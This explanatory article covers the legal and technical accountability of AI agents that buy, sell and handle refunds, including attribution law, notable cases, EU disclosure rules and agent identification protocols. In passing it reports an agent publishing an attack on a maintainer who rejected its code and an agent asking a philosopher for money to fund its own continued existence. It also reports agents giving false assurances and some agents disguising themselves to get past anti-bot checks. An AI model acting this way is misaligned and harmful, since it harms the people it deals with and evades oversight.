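# Accountability of AI agents that transact with people and institutions

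## What would it mean for an AI agent's dealings to be accountable?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions, such as placing an order or cancelling a booking, without a person approving each step. In 2026 such agents began to buy, sell and handle refunds for the general public. Their dealings are accountable if someone has to answer for them. When an agent's mistake loses a shopper money, or an airline's software cancels the wrong flight, it matters whether the person who bears the loss can find out what happened, take it to someone with the power to judge it, and get it corrected. The subject draws on contract law, payment systems and computer security, and its central concept comes from the study of public administration.

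*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from earlier software in two ways. Unlike a chatbot that interacts only with its user, an agent also acts outside the conversation, for instance on a flight-booking website. It can also work from a loose instruction and fill in the rest, where a conventional program needs exact instructions. Much of the difficulty with accountability comes from this second difference, because the agent may decide details of a purchase that no person chose.

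The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The provider is the company that builds or hosts the agent, and is often not the principal. When someone shops with Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, the shopper is the principal and Meta is the provider. A controller is anyone who can direct, change or stop the agent. A Muse user can cancel an errand and Meta can alter the software, so one agent may have two controllers with very different powers. The counterparty is the person or institution on the other side of the transaction, such as the shop.

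### Three kinds of transaction

Most public discussion concerns agents that buy for a person. In November 2026, Reuters gave Muse a $200 budget and asked it to find presents for five fictional relatives (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). Muse suggested items, asked for approval before completing purchases, and bought five things within the budget. It also reached the final step eleven times without being able to finish. In a purchase like this, the person most likely to lose out is the agent's principal, who may have a complaint against the provider, the shop or both.

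An agent may also sell or decide for an institution, and then the person at risk is the counterparty. *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reported the complaint of a Delta customer who wanted to cancel the outbound half of a round trip and keep the flight home. Delta's AI Concierge told her that the flight home remained booked. The refund record she posted listed both flights and showed that Delta had returned all 32,400 miles she had spent. By her account, Delta's staff then said they could not help, and a one-way ticket home would cost almost twice as much. This is one passenger's account, and the blog could only guess at the technical cause, but her position is typical. She could not adjust the agent, and Delta, the agent's principal, also employed the people who heard her complaint.

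Sometimes nobody dealing with an agent knows who controls it. Early in 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a code submission from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, according to a post of his quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent responded by publishing an attack on him. In a later post, which the AI Incident Database lists under *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh described it as an agent "of unknown ownership". Its operator eventually came forward voluntarily. No money changed hands, but it easily could in a similar case. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* reports that an agent wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord asking whether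 he might help finance its continued existence. Anyone who paid in response to such a message and later wanted the money back would first have to find out who had received it.

### How far agents already buy unaided

*AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (Marketplace, 2026) notes that the 2026 holiday season was the first in which assistants that can complete a purchase were widely available. The best-known ones still need the user's approval before they pay. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to a limited group of American subscribers on 13 November, requires the user to check the goods, the amount and the card and to confirm every purchase, according to the Polish report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). OpenAI plans to let users set limits within which the agent can buy more independently. Walmart has already announced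 a similar option, in which customers approve each order by default but may let an agent spend up to a cap, such as $50, $100 or $200.

AI agents spend small sums. They bought about $20 million of goods and services through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, over the busiest shopping week of the year, according to The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026). Enter.co's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) compares this with the roughly $40 billion that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. The consultancy Bain puts agents at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). Muse, one of the agents that pay through Link, asked Reuters for approval, so the purchases that no human checked must total less than these figures.

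Daily spending through Link's agent wallet rose almost eightyfold between early September and mid-November, though from a very low base, according to Inc. Russia (2026). In a survey by the identity company Okta, cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 31% of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, as did 62% of early adopters.

### Accountability as a relation

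In ordinary speech, "accountable" is a compliment that covers openness, fairness and good management. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough for researchers to check whether accountability was present. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the actor's account. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a bank that handles a disputed payment, or a customer with some power over the seller.

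Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of sanctions, is necessary. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who include possible sanctions in the definition, arguing that without them an actor is merely volunteering information. A forum that could impose sanctions but hears a good explanation and does nothing further has still held the actor to account. Bovens also preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone yet are effective at securing redress, and because bad publicity or a lost career may matter as much as a fine.

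Bovens had the European Union's public bodies in mind, so his definition needs some care when applied to shopping and refunds. Officials often have a formal duty to report to auditors, courts or parliaments. A software company owes a stranger an account of its conduct only where a contract, a statute or the rules of a payment network require one, so in private dealings the duty must first be established. Bovens also assumes that the actor is a person or an organisation. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, and a fine or a lost reputation does not affect a program. An "accountable agent" can therefore only be shorthand for an agent whose conduct some person or company must explain and answer for, and who that is in law is a separate question.

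The forum need not be the actor's principal, and for agents this may be the most useful part of the scheme. Engineers tend to ask whether an agent does what its user or provider wants. But a shopping agent could do everything its user wants while misleading every shop it deals with, and a refund agent could do exactly what the airline intended and still deny passengers the money they were owed. The shops and passengers are not the agent's principals, so they need a forum that is separate from both the agent and its principal.

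Bovens also described two problems that agents seem likely to make worse. In the "problem of many hands", so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. An agent's purchase, for example, may involve the user's instruction, the provider's model, a separate wallet and the shop's software. In the "problem of many eyes", one actor answers to several forums that apply different standards. A bank may care whether the cardholder authorised a payment, while a consumer regulator may care whether the seller described the goods fairly, so the same purchase can meet one standard and fail the other.

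### What the relation requires in practice

Accountability therefore has several conditions. An identifiable person or company must be answerable for the agent, because somebody has to give the account. There must be a record, because nobody can explain a purchase without knowing how it came about. The forum must also be able to obtain that record in order to question it. A log that never leaves the provider's servers is of little use to a customer or a small-claims judge.

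If accountability is to serve the people who deal with AI agents, they also need a way to challenge an outcome themselves. This condition goes a little beyond Bovens, whose definition leaves open who can start the forum's review. A regulator that examined an airline's refund software once a year would satisfy his definition without helping a passenger stranded this week. People also need a remedy, which is narrower than a consequence. A fine paid to the state may change how the airline behaves, but it does not return anyone's fare.

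Four devices recur in proposals to meet these conditions:

- A receipt is a signed record of one action, made when it happens or just after and given to someone who may need to prove it, and it serves the conditions of record and access together.
- An audit trail is the ordered record of an agent's actions over time, which lets others reconstruct how an outcome arose, and it serves the condition of a record where a single receipt would show too little.
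- Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge an outcome and get it changed, and it joins the challenge to the remedy.
- An exit right is a right to refuse to deal with an agent, to revoke its authority, or to leave its provider without undue loss. It supplies a consequence, in lost business, though it recovers nothing that has already gone.

### Why inspection is not enough

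Computer scientists often use "accountability" in a narrower sense. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditing, auditability and accountability. Auditing means reconstructing what an agent did, checking it against a policy and assigning responsibility. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Accountability, for them, is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and, if it did not, who or what was responsible.

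Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an e-mail disclosing something it should not have. A complete audit would establish what the agent did, in what context, whether this broke the policy, which component or chain of components was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. These findings are useful, but they don't undo the disclosure or oblige the company to tell the customer, compensate them or change the software. The responsible component might be a third-party tool, which cannot apologise or pay compensation. By Bovens's standard, the audit has supplied the material for an account, but no one has yet begun to account for the disclosure.

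The Delta passenger's story is a non-technical example of the same point. She knew which company ran the agent, and she had its written assurance that her flight home was safe and a refund record that contradicted it. This was clear evidence, but by her account it got her nothing, because the people she showed it to would not restore the booking. Better logs alone would not have helped her, though another forum might have judged differently.

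Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which seems too strong if "accountable" has Bovens's meaning. He observed that courts often deal with the problem of many hands by holding the whole organisation to account for the result, without working out which official did what. A court could likewise hold an agent's provider to account using only the instruction and the ticket, without knowing the steps between them. How much of a record a dispute needs depends on what the forum has to decide. The claim is more persuasive when the aim is to learn from mistakes. A company that refunds every complaint without reading it gives its customers a remedy, but it cannot explain the errors and will probably repeat them.

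### A $580 ticket

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a refundable flight and authorizes it to spend up to $600. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $580. When the traveller's plans change, she asks the airline for a refund, and the airline's own agent refuses because the fare does not allow one.

The case is invented but plausible. Travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Link in one week of November 2026, according to Inc. Russia. In a Visa test described by iProUP, 22 agents each made 15 purchases of household goods and electronics, and only 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs. The airline would have to accept bookings made by agents. On 11 November 2026, United stopped outside agents from making reservations and warned of "unintended purchases", as Islands reported in *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Delta and Southwest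 allow approved agents but require the traveller to sign in and finish the checkout, according to Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*.

The traveller is the principal of the agent that bought the ticket, and the airline is its counterparty. When she asks for a refund the positions reverse: the airline is now the principal and she is the counterparty. Neither agent has failed in a way that a simple check would catch. The price was under the limit, and the refusal matched the fare. The traveller is nonetheless out $580 for something she told her agent not to buy, and her case raises these questions:

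- Does the purchase bind her, although it broke her instruction, and does the agent's provider owe her anything?
- Could the airline have known that software was buying the ticket, and for whom?
- What would prove that she authorised only a refundable fare?
- What should the record of the sale have contained, and whose signature on it would the other side believe?
- Can anyone reconstruct why the agent chose that ticket, if the provider keeps the only log?
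- Will her bank reverse the payment, and who then bears the loss?
- Can she get someone with authority at the airline to reconsider the refusal?
- Could she have insisted on dealing with a person, or the airline have turned her agent away?
- Who writes the rules that settle all this, and can the provider or the airline arrange matters so that they never apply?

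## Who is legally bound by what an agent does?

The traveller with the $580 ticket will probably begin by telling the airline that she never agreed to buy it. Whether that helps her depends on attribution, the legal rule for deciding who is treated as having done what an agent did. If the law attributes the booking to her, she has a contract on the non-refundable fare's terms. Otherwise, she has no contract with the airline and can ask for her money back.

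UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws for countries to adopt, separates attribution from liability in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting. In the guide, attribution links a system's output to a person rather than to the system itself. Other rules determine what that person owes and whether a mistake undoes the contract. The traveller might therefore have to accept the booking as her own act and still have a good claim against the company that provided the agent.

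### Tool, representative or person

The simplest theory treats an AI agent as a tool, so whoever uses it is bound by what it does. The traveller is bound by the booking just as if she had clicked on the wrong fare herself. This helps sellers, who need not investigate what passed between a buyer and her software. It also helps the traveller later, because the refund agent's refusal counts as the airline's own act. But the theory gives no weight to her instruction, and unlike someone who clicks on the wrong fare, she had no chance to notice the mistake.

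A second theory borrows from the law on human agents, such as brokers and assistants. A human agent binds the principal when acting with actual authority, which covers what the principal asked for and whatever else the agent could reasonably think she wanted. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, when the postal service would have charged $75. The boss set a deadline but didn't specify a carrier, so the more expensive choice was probably within the assistant's implied authority. The flight agent had no such authority to buy a non-refundable fare, because the traveller asked for a refundable one and no reasonable assistant would have thought she had consented to anything else.

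The airline could rely on apparent authority, which binds a principal whose own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The traveller gave her agent a card and perhaps a login, and people buy non-refundable tickets every day. A private limit that she never told the airline about probably would not defeat its claim. On these facts, the agency theory gives the same result as the tool theory. The results would differ if the agent had bought twelve identical tickets for one passenger, because the airline could not then reasonably have believed that she wanted them.

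The analogy to human agents fails when an agent has neither kind of authority. A human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable for the deal, and one who hides the principal's existence becomes a party to the contract. Desai and Riedl explain that these rules push human agents to stay within their authority and disclose whom they represent. Software does not respond to the threat of liability, and if the traveller were not bound by the contract, the airline would have nobody to hold liable unless the law put the provider in the agent's place.

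The third theory would make the agent itself a legal person, as a company is. Desai and Riedl cite Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who concluded in 2011 that the law would eventually need to do this as agents became more independent. Personhood would not automatically free the traveller from what the agent agreed to, because a travel agency is already a legal person and still binds its customers. But she could also sue the agent, which could owe her $580 for ignoring her instruction. If the agent had no money or insurance, she would be unable to collect, and the provider would be protected from liability. Desai and Riedl oppose personhood for this reason, and UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

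### Contracts that no person reviewed

American legislatures established that software can form contracts long before language models existed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Section 14 covers automated transactions. Under Michigan's version, the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, as when a customer clicks through an online checkout.

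The traveller therefore cannot escape being bound merely because she never saw the fare. Section 14 settles only that point, both for her and for the airline. According to a commentary in the records of the Alaska Legislature, the Act is not a general contracting statute and does not change the substantive rules of contract. Ordinary state law still determines whether she agreed to this particular contract or can undo it for mistake.

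UNCITRAL's Model Law, which the commission adopted in July 2024, goes further, although it has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 first looks to any procedure for attribution that the parties have agreed. Without one, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests several things for a court to consider:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings
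- who benefited from the action
- what kind of contract it was
- what is customary in the trade

The user need not have known about the system's individual steps, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, comes closest to freeing the traveller from the purchase. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the person behind the action could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The traveller would struggle to meet either condition. Agents make unsuitable purchases often enough, as the Visa test showed, that the airline could argue this one was foreseeable. The airline's system also received only a normal order for a normal fare. If the order had included the words "refundable only", the airline could hardly have claimed ignorance.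 Even then, Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and the airline could exclude it in the booking terms it writes.

The Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, dealt with a far more expensive mistake in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making trades, the standing offers that keep a market supplied. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers, so the program lost access to outside prices. Six days later the exchange's software calculated that two traders could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether when the exchange had too few orders, though the market rate was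 about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the traders had been mistaken and B2C2 had known it, or should have. Nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the majority (four judges, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020)) considered the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so its offers reflected what he had intended. The judges asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They would also have considered anything he learned before the trades. He had chosen the default price partly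 to keep the program running when orders were scarce. The trial judge had found no sinister motive, and Quoine lost on the contract claim.

Part of the reasoning applies easily to AI agents. The majority found that the traders were wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. It compared Quoine's failure to a falsehood that leads someone to accept a stranger's offer. If the stranger did not know about the falsehood, the contract stands. By the same logic, a defect in the traveller's agent would not undo her contract with the airline, and her complaint would be against the provider.

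The test of the programmer's knowledge works poorly for an agent built on a language model, because the agent is not deterministic in the court's sense and no engineer decided what it should do with this particular fare. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses this problem in the Singaporean law of mistake. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which that person used it, but they left the matter to judges. This open question makes little difference to the traveller, because an ordinary booking system sold her the ticket. It would matter if the airline sold through a negotiating agent that detected signs of a confused buyer and raised its price. *Quoine* does not settle whether the airline would then "know" of the mistake.

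### Businesses that deploy agents

Courts and regulators have had less difficulty when a business uses an agent to deal with its customers. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for return flights from Vancouver to Toronto and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

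The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", called it a remarkable submission, and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

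The case is more famous than its legal weight warrants. Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to an academic mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the tribunal did not decide whether better evidence of those terms would have changed the outcome. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on a careless statement and did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a contractual promise. That reasoning would also fit the case of the Delta passenger, who relied on a written assurance too, though an American court would not have to follow it.

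British businesses have clearer guidance. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) says that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance explains existing law and creates no new duties. Its comparison with an employee resembles agency law, but it includes no defence for a business whose agent exceeded its instructions.

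If British law applied to the ticket, the airline could not blame the supplier of its refund agent, but the traveller would still need a right to a refund under a statute or the contract. Another of the regulator's examples, a service whose AI agent finds deals for customers, may help her more. The regulator expects the results to match each customer's criteria. The provider of her shopping agent sold her a similar service, and a non-refundable ticket did not match her criteria. The example covers recommendations rather than purchases, but there is little reason to hold an agent that spends the customer's money to a lower standard.

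California instead removed a defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants may still raise other defences and bring evidence about causation or foreseeability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted, which seems right. The traveller would still need a ground for suing, such as breach of contract or negligence, and the statute does not determine how a developer and a user should share the loss.

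### Providers and chains of agents

The law is least settled between the person who uses an agent and the company that provides it. UNCITRAL deliberately left this relationship out of the Model Law. In its earlier texts, it assumed that the parties to a contract ran their own systems or had someone run them on their behalf. In its new guide, it recognises that they now often rely on third parties' systems, over which they have limited control. The guide still attributes the action to the user, but preserves any claim she may have against the provider.

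That claim will usually depend on the provider's terms of service. Desai and Riedl expect these to resemble ordinary software terms, which disclaim perfect operation, and they note that software companies have more power than their users. The traveller could be held responsible to the airline for a choice that the provider's model made, with little or no recourse against the provider. The tool theory is least convincing here, because it puts the risk on the user for being in charge of the tool, even though the provider decides how carefully the agent checks a fare before buying.

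A court could use the guide's list of factors to attribute the booking to the provider instead of to her, particularly if the provider had steered her towards a fare that paid it commission. That would be odd, because the provider would become party to a contract for a flight that only she could take. It makes more sense to keep her as the party to the contract and deal with compensation separately.

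Chains of agents complicate that second argument. Her shopping agent might pass the job to a travel site's agent, which then deals with the airline's, and the word "refundable" might disappear at the first handover. The travel site's agent would have carried out the request it received, but her provider might reply that the request was complete and the travel site's agent misread it. In California neither company could blame the software's autonomy, but each could dispute that its own system had caused the loss. In *Quoine* the court could trace the failure to one company's oversight, and the programs had run exactly as written. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that AI systems are harder to explain and trace, and that the parties may lack access to information about a third party's system.

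### Is new law needed?

Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, wrote their article partly in reply to scholars who want new controls on agents, including Jonathan Zittrain and Noam Kolt. Zittrain has warned that a simple order from Domino's could turn into a thousand pizzas, and Kolt argues that the usual methods of disciplining human agents have no simple equivalents for software. Desai and Riedl agree that agency law does not fit software directly. They propose to use it as a list of harms to prevent, and argue that engineering already prevents many of them.

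Their main evidence is the application programming interface, or API, the set of requests that one program will accept from another. An agent can complete a purchase only if the shop's system accepts the order and the bank's system approves the payment. In their example, a historian asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a book listed at $24 million because two sellers' pricing algorithms have been reacting to each other. It tries to buy the book, but the historian's card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, so no court has to consider whether the agent had authority.

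The $580 ticket would pass every one of these checks, because spending controls catch excessive amounts and the traveller's instruction was about the type of ticket. A booking API could include a "refundable only" field and reject any other fare. This would be more reliable than a forgetful human assistant, but someone would have to build it. Desai and Riedl argue that erroneous purchases are in nobody's interest, so companies will work to reduce them and will block agents that make too many. That is persuasive for a $24 million book that no one can pay for, but an airline that keeps $580 for a ticket it need not refund has less reason to help prevent the mistake.

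Desai and Riedl also make two observations that limit their own argument. Some agents operate a computer through its screen or command line, as a person would, and so avoid the limits of knowing only certain APIs. Computer science also has no counterpart to the duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first. They want developers to build this duty into the training that shapes a model's behaviour. The proposal is sensible, but the company training the model may have interests that conflict with the principal's.

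The disasters that attract the most attention are a weak argument for new law. A restaurant that receives an order for a thousand pizzas from a private house has good reason to doubt that the customer expected it, and such doubts matter under both apparent authority and Article 8. The case is stronger for mistakes that look like normal purchases, because the existing rules protect the seller, hold the user to the contract, and leave her to recover what she can under terms that the provider wrote. A legislature could fix this by giving users a claim against the provider when an agent disregards an express instruction, and by preventing terms of service from removing that claim. This would not require making agents legal persons or disturbing the airline's contract. Providers would probably respond by charging more or by asking for approval more often, which would make agents less convenient.

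## How can people tell which agent they are dealing with, and for whom it acts?

The traveller with the $580 ticket knows whom to complain to, because she chose her agent's provider and the airline's name is on the ticket. People who deal with someone else's agent often don't know. They may need to find out whether they are dealing with an AI, which agent it is, and which person or company it acts for.

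A person can know whether they are dealing with an agent, which agent it is, or for whom it acts without knowing all three. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, knew that an AI agent called MJ Rathbun had attacked him, but not who ran it. The airline that sold the $580 ticket had the traveller's name but may not have known that software made the booking. A website's operator can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT's agent without learning which OpenAI customer wanted the goods.

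People need different facts about an agent for different purposes. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer needs to know whether an AI wrote it. A shop that wants to block one misbehaving agent needs a reliable way to recognise it. Anyone who wants their money back needs the name and address of a person or company, because a court cannot collect from a program.

### The duty to disclose

In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. The duty also binds providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, as the law firm Seyfarth explains in *European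 Commission Press Release* (2026).

The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out. The detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted on 20 July. Under the guidelines, an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with a person must design the agent to identify itself wherever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

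The requirement to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the other requirements. Article 50(1) requires providers only to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines are not binding. A provider that disclosed the AI but not the principal could argue in court that it had complied with the Act.

Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission lists complaints handling among the riskier settings where people are likely to need reminders. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague label such as "assistant" or a watermark that only machines can read. A provider can omit the notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. It does not cover helpdesk chatbots, so an airline's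 refund agent would have to identify itself as AI.

A person who uses an agent to shop for their own household has no duties under the Act, but the company that supplied the agent does. The Act also covers AI systems released under open-source licences, but not separate components that do not amount to an AI system.

The duty does not apply when no person receives the output. The guidelines exclude calls between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach anyone. They also exclude staff who use AI to help write to customers, provided that the staff properly review what they send. When the traveller's agent booked her flight through the airline's website, it interacted only with the airline's software, so Article 50(1) gave the airline no right to know that an agent was buying.

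An agent can also falsely name a principal who has no connection to it. The Commission therefore encourages agents to identify themselves in a way that others can verify, where feasible. It suggests using the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, which can store electronic attestations of who an agent is and what it may do.

### Signed requests

Websites have traditionally recognised software by two clues. One is the User-Agent string, a line of text in which a program gives its own name, and which any other program can copy. The other is the IP address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a cryptographic signature instead. Their protocol, known as Web Bot Auth, is a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains many of the internet's technical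 standards. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. Whenever the agent contacts a website, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request. It adds the address of the public key and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has stored, and checks that the signature matches.
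4. If it does, the website can treat the address as the agent's identifier, and can admit, limit or block the agent under that name.

A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

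The signature also may not cover what the agent ordered. The draft allows agents to sign the full contents of a request but requires them to sign only the name of the website and the address of the key. Anyone who captured a request with this minimal signature could attach the signature to a different order on the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. A minimal signature would help the airline show which service contacted it, but would be poor evidence of which fare the agent requested.

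Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, applies the same signing technique to shopping. It is meant to help a shop tell an approved shopping agent from a hostile bot, and it can also carry information about the customer.

### One agent, many customers

A signature normally identifies a service, which may have millions of users. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts an example from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, in which an imaginary personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. A store that dealt only with Ezra cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords, its only option is to ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

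Chan and colleagues address this by giving each agent instance an identifier. An instance is the copy of an agent that runs for a particular user, with its own history and tools. The identifier might also carry an identity binding or a certification, which they treat as separate from the identifier itself. Identity binding verifies a person or company and then links them to the agent, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. Certification attests to some property of the agent, such as whether it deletes confidential information after use.

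An identifier of this kind could be used to recognise an agent across different websites, which an ordinary login cannot do. It could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would help investigators when an operator splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. But it is useful only if other parties recognise it, and a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

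Cloudflare proposed its own answer, Trusted Agent Delegation, on 5 November 2026 with the identity company Tools for Humanity. The scheme includes a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for a single account. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), this ID lets a website act against one customer of a shared agent without affecting the others. A bank could then block the password guesser and still serve Ezra's other clients. The scheme is at an early stage, and Rijo notes that the coalition promoting it has not named its members.

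### How many agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of actual practice. The researchers selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and recorded 45 pieces of information about each as of 31 December 2025. Seven of them did the coding, each covering one group of questions across all 30 agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four replied with anything substantive.

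The researchers read public documents and did not test how the agents behaved. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Some of those 21 may still disclose it, so the researchers' summary that "most agents do not disclose" goes further than their method allows. The other nine do not necessarily all disclose either. The finding does show that an outsider usually could not learn from the provider whether to expect disclosure.

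Seven agents published stable User-Agent strings and IP addresses that websites could check to recognise them. Six used strings like the Chrome browser's, along with home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

An agent can look like Chrome without intending to deceive. Many agents run on Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. Other cases are harder to excuse. The company Browser Use marketed its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has defended ignoring websites' instructions to bots by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". Even if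 that is right, it justifies only the assistant's access to the site, not withholding whom it acts for, since a business can still ask a human assistant who phones in an order whom she is calling for.

Some of this has changed since the end of 2025. Google is experimenting with signing some requests from its Google-Agent, but it advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and other older checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. By November 2026, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had passed 800 entries and was receiving about 50 applications a week, Biometric Update reports. The largest change is probably Article 50, which makes providers responsible for designing disclosure into their systems. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally left disclosure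 to those businesses, which fits poorly with that rule.

### Registration

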